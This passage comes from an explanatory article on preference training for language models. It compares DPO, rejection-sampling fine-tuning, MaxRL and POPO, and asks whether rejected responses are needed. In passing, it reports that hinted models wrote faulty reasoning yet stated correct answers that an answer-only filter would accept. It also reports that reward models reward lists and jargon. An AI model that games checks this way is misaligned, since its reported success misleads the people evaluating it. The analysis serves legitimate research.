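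In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) deliberately produced this effect. They ended each UltraFeedback response with a signed first name, chosen from lists of names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, built to favour some of the names, then voted on the responses. When two responses differed only in the race suggested by the name, the one with the favoured group's name won with log-odds of 0.70. After DPO, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters signed with that group's names 99% of the time, up from 52%.

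Copying the winners would have had a much smaller effect. If half the pairs differ in the marker and judges favour it 67% of the time, it appears in 58% of the winning responses, and SFT on those responses would aim for 58%. (Ferrara and colleagues' starting model was fine-tuned on winners and still signed almost evenly, but they seem to have balanced it deliberately.)

Real annotators produce the same kind of bias. On MultiPref, a public set of comparisons by 227 people, DPO lengthened the Qwen model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 310 to 378. Both models had already been through SFT on chosen responses, so the extra length came from the contrastive stage. Longer answers are sometimes better, however. DPO also doesn't always amplify what annotators prefer. The same annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO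 barely changed how often the models used it.

Reward models learn shortcuts too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and showed both versions to preference models and to people. The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases, and people mostly liked the lists as well. Reward models did worse on vague answers and needless jargon, disagreeing with the human majority more than half the time.

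Some datasets leave more room for shortcuts than others. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark RewardBench 2 for superficial features that predict which response lost. In one subset, only one of the top ten features was a word, and most of the others concerned length and formatting. In another subset, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

Some remedies use rejected responses to remove the shortcut. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps the chosen response unchanged and rewrites the rejected one to include the superficial feature, so the feature no longer predicts the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues added responses with exaggerated superficial features as rejected examples, which reduced their reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead trains on selected ties to make a model rely less on irrelevant features.

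Ferrara and colleagues instead change the loss. They add a term for each annotator's taste, so that a win counts for less when the response has a feature the annotator favours, and for more when it goes against that taste. This removed 81–95% of the shift in signatures and about half of the added length. Someone who keeps only good answers can also balance them for length, but can't estimate how much length influenced the judges, because they have no comparisons.

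Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama with reinforcement learning. The answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a swap.

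### Good work in rejected responses

Some rejected answers are correct. For example, a rule-based checker might reject 0.5 because its answer key lists 1/2. *TinyV* (2025) describes such errors as pervasive in reinforcement learning and uses a small language model to re-examine the answers that the rules reject.

Often, only part of a rejected response is bad. A failed proof may contain nine correct steps and one wrong one, but DPO lowers the probability of every token, whether or not it caused the rejection. *SLIME* (2026) warns that this can damage valid syntax and reasoning, and adds a penalty when tokens in the rejected response become extremely unlikely. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the weight on rejected tokens when it estimates that penalising them would interfere with the preferred behaviour.

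The damage is smaller than it looks, because successful answers contain correct steps too. If the two responses in a DPO pair open with identical text, the updates on that text cancel exactly. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the average of its group, has a similar safeguard. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. In a simple version, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If a sound opening step appears in both correct answers and in three of the wrong ones, its total weight is

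$$2\times 0.75-3\times 0.25=0.75$$

so training makes it more likely. In general, an opening step gains if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Later steps follow different text in each answer, so the balance there is only approximate.

Applying GRPO to failures alone removes the safeguard. *TTPO* (2026) does this and has to compensate by penalising only half of the tokens in each failed answer. It selects tokens to which the model assigned low probability, giving priority to positions where the model was otherwise confident, because correct steps usually have high probability.

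Personalisation shows the problem in an extreme form. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, trained models to write like a particular person, with that person's past texts as positives and other people's texts as negatives. But someone else's headline is still a competent headline, and pushing the model away from it punishes competence as well as the other writer's style. Their correction estimates the overlap between the two sets as a fraction $\alpha$ and uses the negative loss

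$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{others}}-\alpha L_{\text{user}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{others}}$ and $L_{\text{user}}$ are the losses from treating each set of texts as rejected. Subtracting the second removes an estimate of what the writers have in common. Ma and colleagues report that this beat both uncorrected negatives and ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts, so even badly contaminated negatives held something useful.

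### Does bias shrink with more responses?

If two responses per prompt are a biased sample, collecting more may reduce the bias. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) extend DPO to compare a set of accepted responses with a set of rejected ones, and prove that "alignment bias" shrinks as one over the square root of the number of responses.

"Bias" has a narrow meaning here. Take some measurable attribute of a response, such as length. Let $\mu_{\mathcal{A}}$ be its average over all acceptable responses, and $\mu_\theta^{(k)}$ its average under a model trained with $k$ accepted and $k$ rejected responses per prompt. The theorem is

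$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu_\theta^{(k)}-\mu_{\mathcal{A}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among acceptable responses to any one prompt. If acceptable laundry advice varies in length with a standard deviation of 80 words, the bound is 80 words with one accepted response, 40 with four and 20 with sixteen.

The proof assumes that the accepted responses are independent random draws from all acceptable ones, and that the trained model reproduces their average. The result then follows from the standard fact that the mean of a sample gets closer to the true mean as the sample grows. The proof doesn't use the rejected responses. If anything, its assumptions suit positive-only training better, since SFT tries to match the accepted responses and DPO can overshoot them, as it did with the signatures.

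The theorem also doesn't cover the most important kind of bias. If annotators prefer long answers, the accepted responses aren't a random sample of the acceptable ones, and collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Random error is a minor concern for a model-wide average because it also cancels across prompts. With one accepted response for each of 10,000 prompts, the 80-word random error in the example falls to 0.8 words.

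The method can still be useful for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline system. They report length-adjusted win rates of 18.4% for their method, 16.6% for DPO and 15.2% for a variant that apparently set one chosen response against several rejected ones. With Llama-3-8B, their method scored 18.4%, DPO 16.9% and the variant 17.3%. Extra rejected responses alone therefore don't account for the method's gain over DPO.

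### What positive-only training keeps

Dropping the rejected responses removes the biases that enter only through them. The model no longer learns to avoid another model's habits, and a good answer that a checker wrongly fails is left out of training instead of being trained against. But someone or something still has to choose which responses to keep, so the data still reflects the judges' tastes.

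Repeated training on only the preferred answers can amplify those biases. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers, then repeat the process. At first, half the answers have some irrelevant feature. When only one of the two answers has it, the judge picks that answer 67% of the time. If each fine-tuned model produces the feature exactly as often as it appeared in the chosen answers, the feature appears in 58% of answers after one round, 74% after three and 86% after five. Positive-only training amplifies the bias in the same direction as DPO did in the signature experiment, but more slowly. If the judge is a reward model with the biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, vague answers and jargon will spread in the same way.

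Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons can show how annotators' tastes differ, but not whether a feature that every annotator likes actually makes answers better. Someone therefore has to decide how often the model should use that feature, whichever kind of training follows.

Positive-only training is also more exposed to wrongly accepted answers, since it learns only from accepted answers. Some checkers can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this case by training only on failures. Its method had the best average pass@16 (the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct) of the reinforcement learning methods compared, and came first in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was on the benchmark where the checker caught the smallest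 share of wrong answers.

### The precedent from image models

Xu and Fang also cite a precedent from computer vision. A network that learns from unlabelled photos turns each one into a list of numbers, called its representation. One way to train the network is to make it give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photo, such as different crops. But the network can do this perfectly by giving every photo the same representation, which is useless. Early methods such as SimCLR and MoCo prevented this collapse by also pushing apart the representations of different photos, which served as negatives.

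BYOL, in 2020, and SimSiam, in 2021, learned useful representations without negative examples. BYOL uses two versions of the network. The first has a small extra part that learns to predict the second's representation, while the second changes slowly, as a running average of the first. SimSiam drops the running average. It holds one of the two representations fixed and updates the network so that the other matches it. Xu and Fang borrow parts of this design for POPO, their positive-only algorithm for language models.

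The precedent from image training shows that a field can be wrong about needing negatives, but it is weak evidence about whether rejected responses are needed. A negative in image training is a different photo that nobody judged to be worse, and it may even show the same breed of dog as the photo it is compared with. Leaving it out loses much less information than leaving out a response that a judge compared with another and found worse.

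In image training, negatives also stopped the network from giving every photo the same representation. Language models don't need negatives for this purpose because they can't give every response a high probability, and SFT worked without negatives long before anyone cited BYOL. Training a language model repeatedly on its own successes can still make its answers too uniform, but this is different from the collapse that negatives prevented in image training.

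Finally, researchers usually use an image representation by training a classifier on it with labelled examples, whose labels supply the distinctions that matter for the task. But a chatbot's answers go straight to users, so if preference training leaves the dryer advice likely, there may be no later stage to correct it.

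## How can a model be trained on good responses alone?

The simplest way is to run SFT on only the chosen responses from a set of preference pairs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) began this way in *RAFT*, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chosen responses from 112,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. SFT can change a model a great deal if a stronger model wrote the responses, but there is an exact limit to how much it can change a model that wrote both responses in each pair itself.

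### The best of two

Suppose a model $\pi$ writes two independent responses to a prompt and a judge picks one. A given response $y$ can win from either position in the pair, so the chosen responses follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=2\,\pi(y\mid x)\,w(y\mid x)$$

where $w$ is the probability that $y$ beats a fresh response from the same model, counting a tie with itself as half a win. SFT with enough data reproduces $q$. It therefore multiplies the probability of each response by twice its win rate. Win rates can't exceed one, so no response can more than double. A response that wins half its comparisons stays where it was, and one that nearly always loses almost disappears.

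If the judge always ranks responses in the same order, $q$ is the best-of-2 distribution: draw two responses and keep the better one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for the best of $n$ draws:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw from the original model is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it is strictly worse. With $n=2$, the right-hand side factors into $\pi(y\mid x)\,(F(y)+F^-(y))$, which is again at most twice the original probability.

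The win rate of best-of-2 against the original model is at most 2/3. To see why, draw three responses, two for the pair and one for the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best of the three, so the pair contains the best one two times in three. For the divergence from the original model, place all responses on a quality scale $u$ from 0 to 1 so that the original model is uniform on it. The better of two draws then has density $2u$, and

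$$D_{\text{KL}}=\int_0^1 2u\log(2u)\,du=\log 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.19\text{ nats}$$

For general $n$ the two limits are $n/(n+1)$ and $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Earlier papers had treated the second formula, for the divergence, as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every response is unlikely, and can be far off when one response is likely.

The developers can repeat the process with new pairs written by the fine-tuned model. After one round, the probability that a draw is no better than $y$ is $F(y)^2$. Keeping the better of two draws from that model squares this probability again, so $k$ rounds give $F(y)^{2^k}$, which is best-of-$2^k$. More passes over the old pairs don't have this effect, because they only fit the same $q$ more closely.

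Here are the four answers to the wine question again, for a judge who ranks the blotting advice (A) first, then white wine (D), bleach (C) and the dryer (B):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| 1 round (best of 2) | 0.190 | 0.003 | 0.420 | 0.388 |
| 2 rounds (best of 4) | 0.344 | <0.001 | 0.179 | 0.478 |
| 3 rounds (best of 8) | 0.570 | <0.001 | 0.032 | 0.399 |
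| 5 rounds (best of 32) | 0.966 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.034 |

One round cuts the probability of the dryer advice by a factor of twenty, although nothing in the loss explicitly lowers it. This differs from the earlier example, in which a step on A alone made B slightly more likely, because training here runs to completion on data that includes the winners of every kind of pairing, such as bleach over dryer. Rare good answers change more slowly, since their probability can at most double each round, however clearly they win.

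A judge's mistakes also slow the decline of bad responses. If the dryer advice wins 10% of its comparisons, it keeps a fifth of its probability after one round.

DPO has no such cap, because its optimum is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and normalized. If two answers are equally likely and their scores differ by 2, SFT on the chosen responses raises the better answer from 50% to 69%, while the DPO optimum on the same pairs is 88% with $\beta=1$ and nearly 100% with $\beta=0.1$. SFT needs new pairs to catch up. A contrastive loss can therefore move the model much further on a fixed set of comparisons, including toward the judges' biases.

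### Rejection sampling in rounds

Dong and colleagues' reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning in a loop. Each round starts from the model that the last round produced, samples $K$ responses to every prompt in a new batch, and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The loop ends when the average reward stops rising. If each round of SFT fitted its data perfectly, $T$ rounds would give best-of-$K^T$, so three rounds with eight responses each would reach best-of-512. No response's probability would rise by more than a factor of 512, and the divergence from the original model would be at most 5.2 nats. "Best" here means scored highest by the reward model, which agreed with held-out human preferences 75.5% of the time, so some of the responses selected as the best of 512 will be ones it overrated.

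They sampled new responses because a model learning the ideal behaviour from a fixed dataset would need examples of roughly everything the ideal model would write, and there are too many possible responses for that. When a model generates its own training data, the data improves as the model does.

RAFT also has practical advantages. It uses only the ranking of responses, so doubling every reward changes nothing. Sampling, scoring and training happen separately, so the hardware needs to hold only one model at a time, whereas PPO usually needs four (the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts rewards). To keep the model close to its starting point, developers can subtract a penalty from each response's reward before ranking, in proportion to how much more likely the response has become. The penalty affects which response is chosen, but the loss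 is still positive-only.

Best-of-$n$ is a reasonable target, because Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it gave a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The idea is older than RAFT. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to "expert iteration" in 2017 and describes a well-known related method from 2022, STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. STaR generates one answer per problem by greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token, and restarts from the original model in every round. For problems the model gets wrong, STaR puts the right answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. In Yao and colleagues' preliminary tests, models given this hint often wrote faulty reasoning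 but still stated the correct answer. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept those solutions.

### Weighting responses by reward

RAFT keeps only the top response. Another option is to train on all the responses and give better ones more weight. The usual justification is expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

Consider a maths problem $x$ with known answer $z$, where the hidden variable is the reasoning $y$ that the model writes on the way. The probability of getting the right answer is a sum over all possible reasoning, which nobody can compute. But for any distribution $Q$ over reasoning, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

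$$\log P_\theta(z\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(y,z\mid x)}{Q(y)}$$

The two sides are equal when $Q$ is the distribution of the model's reasoning given that the answer is right. The expectation step sets $Q$ to that distribution under the current model. The maximisation step holds $Q$ fixed and trains the model to raise the bound. Since the bound equalled the true value before this step, any increase in the bound also makes the right answer more likely.

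With a checker that marks answers right or wrong, developers can easily sample from this $Q$ by having the model write solutions and discarding the wrong ones. The maximisation step is then SFT on the remaining solutions, so EM in this case is rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

The same argument covers graded rewards, provided that they aren't negative. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the samples and $\bar r(x)$ its average reward on the prompt, the loss is

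$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\bar r(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A response with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. Even the weaker response has a positive weight, and it loses probability only because others gain more. The weights depend on where the reward scale places zero, so adding 10 to both rewards would make the two responses count almost equally. The same change would not affect RAFT's ranking or DPO.

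Developers can also weight each response by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score. If the responses are sampled from the reference model, the training target is then the same optimum as in DPO and RLHF. So the doubling limit comes from keeping one response out of two and doesn't apply to positive-only losses in general.

In practice, sampling reintroduces a limit. With $N$ samples per prompt and weights that sum to one, a response's probability can grow on average by at most a factor of $N$ per round, because its expected share of the weight can't exceed its expected number of appearances. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, eight samples will almost never contain it, and no choice of weights can reinforce an answer that wasn't sampled.

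Choosing weights also means deciding how much each prompt counts. Yao and colleagues point out that plain rejection sampling favours easy prompts. With eight samples per problem, a problem the model solves three quarters of the time supplies about six training examples, while one it solves an eighth of the time supplies about one. Their variant, GVM-RAFT, estimates each problem's acceptance rate and gradient size, then uses these estimates to divide the sampling budget between problems so that the overall gradient is less noisy. They report that it converged two to four times faster than plain RAFT and reached higher accuracy.

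### MaxRL and the weight of hard problems

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a weight for each problem from the training objective. Let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a problem, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of $p$. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims at the average of $\log p$, which is what maximum likelihood would do if every possible solution could be summed. By the chain rule,

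$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

so a problem that the model rarely solves gets a large weight. This gradient equals the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers alone. To estimate it, the algorithm samples $N$ answers, averages the gradients of the correct ones, and skips the problem if there are none. Dividing instead by $N$, the number of all samples, would give ordinary reinforcement learning.

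The logarithm also has a neat link to repeated sampling. Its series expansion is $\log p=-\sum_k (1-p)^k/k$, and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ answers in a row all fail. Hence

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises only the first term of this decomposition, while MaxRL with $N$ samples optimises the first $N$ terms, so extra samples improve the objective as well as reducing noise. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same decomposition to extend MaxRL to graded rewards.

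The table shows the weight each method gives to the gradient of a problem's pass rate. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which produces a different curve.

| Pass rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives a nearly mastered problem as much weight as a nearly impossible one.

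The version of MaxRL used in the experiments gives failed answers explicit negative updates, although the method looks positive-only. To reduce noise, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by that average. With four correct answers out of sixteen, each correct answer gets a weight of 3 and each failure a weight of −1. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient almost unchanged.

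In experiments on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. Training used about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 answers per problem, and ran for 1,000 steps. MaxRL also raised pass@k above that of the base model in seven of eight cases, and when a perfect checker picked out the right answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times less sampling than GRPO. Both methods penalise failures, so the comparison tests how to weight hard problems and gives little evidence on whether to use negative examples.

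### One loss for every stage

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) leaves out the subtraction. Each correct answer gets a weight of one over the group's pass rate, and each incorrect answer gets zero. If four of sixteen answers are correct, each correct one has a weight of four. The loss is then an ordinary weighted log-likelihood, the same kind that developers use for pretraining and SFT. A single batch can mix web text, worked solutions and the model's own correct answers, which is the paper's main subject.

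In the first set of experiments, a model with 124 million parameters learned from 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles, each of which asks who lives on which floor of a tower. It then went through reinforcement learning on puzzles whose clues combined the familiar steps in new ways. Each update used 32 puzzles, with 16 answers for each. Song and colleagues trained one group of models on the stages in sequence. For the other group, they mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and into the reinforcement learning. Both groups used positive-only updates.

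These are the scores of the best sequential recipe, in per cent. The first row shows scores after 6,000 updates on puzzles with eight or nine people. The other two rows show scores after 12,000 updates on a wider range of puzzle sizes.

| People in the test puzzles | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 1.86 | 24.54 | 73.51 |
| 10–11 | 0.03 | 16.91 | 64.80 |
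| 12 (absent from training) | 0.00 | 5.58 | 35.90 |

The best mixed runs had higher pass@1 on all three tests. In the second row, only about one in 270 groups of sixteen answers would have contained a success before reinforcement learning. The training set also included smaller puzzles, though, so the model could begin with those and work up. Successes alone can evidently produce a large improvement from a very low start. The experiment can't show whether penalising failures would have added anything, because no group penalised them.

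The second set of experiments comes closer to testing whether good responses alone are enough. Song and colleagues trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters on about 12,000 maths problems for 12,000 updates. Average accuracy on the maths benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K rose from 12.19% to 24.75% with positive-only updates and no other data, and to 24.16% with the version of MaxRL that penalises failures. Pass@32 was 68.88% with positive-only updates and 68.56% with MaxRL.

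The two results are nearly equal, but the runs differed in other ways. The positive-only run trained on answers written by older copies of the model, while the other run used fresh answers. In spot checks of similar runs, the older copies were 12 to 44 updates behind. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about whether the second model first had an extra training stage on 240 million tokens of general data.

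Mixing general data into the reinforcement learning helped the model keep what it already knew. When 5% of tokens came from the general corpus, maths accuracy was 23.85%. Loss on held-out text from that corpus fell by 0.147 nats per token, whereas it rose by 0.074 without mixing. Accuracy on a set of science questions was 65.1%, compared with 50.2% without mixing, but coding accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 20.3%.

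Song and colleagues also compared two ways of weighting correct answers when training on them alone. One gave every correct answer the same weight, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other divided the weight by the pass rate. Dividing by the pass rate gave higher pass@32 in maths in all six mixing setups. With 2% general data, for example, pass@32 was 69.6%, compared with 67.7% for equal weighting, while single-answer accuracy was slightly lower, at 24.0% compared with 24.8%. This fits the theory, since the logarithm puts weight on solving a problem at least once in many attempts.

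None of these methods can learn from a problem that the model never solves, but expert solutions can provide the missing examples. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains on expert solutions and uses the model's own attempts only to weight them. The model tries each problem twice, and the method weights the SFT loss on the expert solution by one minus the pass rate, so the weight is one if both attempts fail and zero if both succeed.

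Wen and colleagues got mixed results against GRPO. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, plain SFT on the expert solutions lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4% and GRPO raised it to 59.4%. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the weighted version scored 24.2%, no better than plain SFT, and GRPO scored 36.2%. They present their method as an option for small models that needs little compute, and don't claim that it replaces reinforcement learning.

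### Positive-Only Policy Optimization

POPO, Xu and Fang's algorithm, is the most elaborate of these methods and the one with the most explicit case against negatives. For each problem the model writes eight answers, and a checker picks out the set $S^+$ of correct ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POPO}}=-\sum_{y\in S^+}w(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\;-\;0.01\,H(\pi_\theta),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in S^+}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}$$

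The weights add up to one for each problem with at least one correct answer, so, as in MaxRL, the number of correct answers doesn't affect how much the problem counts. POPO gives more weight to correct answers that are already more probable under the model. If there are two correct answers and one is three times as probable as the other, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For long answers, the formula, taken literally, can give nearly all the weight to the most probable one. Two 500-token solutions whose average log-probability per token differs by only 0.01 differ in total probability by a factor of about 150.

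That could make the answers more uniform, so the last term rewards entropy, $H$, a measure of how varied the model's output is. The middle term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$, replaces the usual KL penalty. It penalises differences between the model's internal representations of correct answers and those of an anchor, a second copy of the model kept as a slow running average, as in BYOL. After each step, every anchor parameter is set to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. Xu and Fang prove that the distance between the model and the anchor stays bounded, at less than 0.001 for typical settings. But the anchor keeps moving too, so the proof doesn't limit how far the model can drift from where it started.

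#### The implicit negative gradient

Xu and Fang also prove a theorem meant to show why explicit negatives are unnecessary. They treat every possible response as having its own logit and differentiate the loss with respect to the logit of an incorrect response $y'$:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{POPO}}}{\partial z_{y'}}=\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\Big[1+0.01\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)+H\big)\Big]$$

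The bracketed term is positive unless the response is extremely unlikely, so a training step lowers the logit of almost every wrong answer. It lowers the logits of more probable wrong answers by a larger amount.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't support Xu and Fang's conclusion that the probability of every incorrect response falls. A response can become more likely even as its logit falls, as the dryer advice did after a step on A in the four-answer example. Wrong answers lose probability as a group, but individual ones may gain it. The main term, $\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$, is the same in plain SFT, so the theorem gives no reason to expect POPO to suppress errors better than SFT does.

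#### Results

Xu and Fang trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. All scores are pass@8 percentages, and the averages cover all five benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a competition set of 30 problems.

| Starting model | GRPO, average | POPO, average | GRPO, AIME 2025 | POPO, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 50.22 | 53.06 | 16.25 | 23.33 |
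| R1-Distill-1.5B | 57.03 | 59.92 | 26.32 | 27.86 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 61.20 | 63.12 | 30.00 | 36.67 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 65.60 | 66.22 | 33.33 | 36.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.72 | 29.84 | 6.67 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 47.81 | 50.15 | 16.67 | 20.00 |

POPO's headline result is a score of 36.67% on AIME 2025 with Qwen-Math-7B, against 30.00% for GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is two problems. POPO also averaged higher than GRPO on all six models, which is more persuasive, though its lead is smaller against Dr. GRPO and DAPO, two refinements of GRPO. Both averaged about 62.2 on Qwen-Math-7B, and on R1-Distill-7B Dr. GRPO's average of 66.21 was level with POPO's.

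R1-Distill-7B was also the model on which POPO fell slightly behind GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and Fang suggest that the model's answers varied too little for exploration to work well, and that failed answers might have been more informative there. Because all the scores are pass@8, they don't show how often a single answer is right.

Xu and Fang removed or changed one part at a time, and these ablations help explain where the gain comes from. They used Qwen-Math-1.5B and averaged its scores on AIME 2025 and a set of Olympiad problems.

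| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full POPO | 37.26 |
| Correct answers only, equal weights | 32.89 |
| No similarity penalty | 31.74 |
| No moving average | 30.85 |
| All answers, weighted by probability | 30.70 |
| All answers, equal weights | 23.00 |

In the runs behind the two "all answers" rows, POPO raised the likelihood of the wrong answers along with the right ones. The results show that imitating mistakes is bad for a model, which hardly anyone disputes. They aren't evidence that negative updates do harm, because those runs didn't use any.

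GRPO averages 33.28 with the same model on the same two benchmarks. Every reduced version of POPO scores lower, including the one that trains on correct answers with equal weights. If the ablations are a fair guide, POPO's lead over GRPO depended on the weights and the anchor, not on dropping the failed answers. Xu and Fang didn't try adding either the weights or the anchor to a method that also penalises failures.

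## Does theory say that negative examples are needed?

POPO beat GRPO without penalising failed answers, but comparing two algorithms can't settle whether training needs negatives in principle. Two bodies of theory are relevant to that question. Policy gradient theory describes how negative updates change the average training step, and the theory of learning from positive data describes what a learner can work out if it never sees an error.

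### Baselines in reinforcement learning

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, samples a response from the model and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, wrong answers cause no update, so the model learns only from correct ones. But most researchers subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. A wrong answer then has a weight of $-b$, so when $b$ is positive, the update lowers that answer's probability.

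The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof, and credit the result to Williams in 1992:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Pushing up every answer as often as the model writes it has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

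Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model picks the correct one with probability 0.25. The gradient on the correct answer's logit is 0.75 times the weight if the sample is correct, and −0.25 times the weight if it is wrong. With no baseline, a quarter of samples contribute 0.75 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct sample contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, so the average is still 0.1875.

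| Baseline | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Expected gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1875 | 0.012 |

The baseline of 0.75 comes from Dayan's 1990 formula for the baseline that minimizes noise when there are two outcomes. In the last row, the model trains only on failures, but the expected gradient is the same as when it trains only on successes.

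An example with only two possible answers overstates the value of negatives, because lowering the probability of the wrong answer must raise that of the right one. In the wine example, suppose the blotting advice (A), with a probability of 0.10, is the only correct answer of the four. The variance summed over all four logits is 0.111 for successes alone, 0.092 with a baseline equal to the pass rate, and 0.429 for failures alone. Giving failures some negative weight still helps, but much less than with two answers.

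On fresh samples, negative updates reduce noise without changing what the model learns on average. Extra samples would have the same effect. In the two-answer problem, a baseline of 0.25 reduces noise as much as using 2.25 times as many samples.

### Where the equivalence fails

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. Methods such as GRPO don't meet this condition because their baseline is the group's average reward, which includes the sampled answer's own reward. If the method only subtracts this average, the harm is small, because the expected gradient keeps its direction and is only multiplied by $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of answers per group.

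Finite batches cause a bigger difference, because each update depends on the solutions that happen to be sampled, not on the average over all possible samples. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using either of two equally good solutions. Without a baseline, training reinforces each sampled solution with weight 1. These updates cancel on average, but if one solution happens to be sampled more often, it becomes more likely to be sampled again, and the model can end up using only that one. Subtracting a baseline equal to the pass rate, which is 1 here, makes both weights zero, so the model doesn't change.

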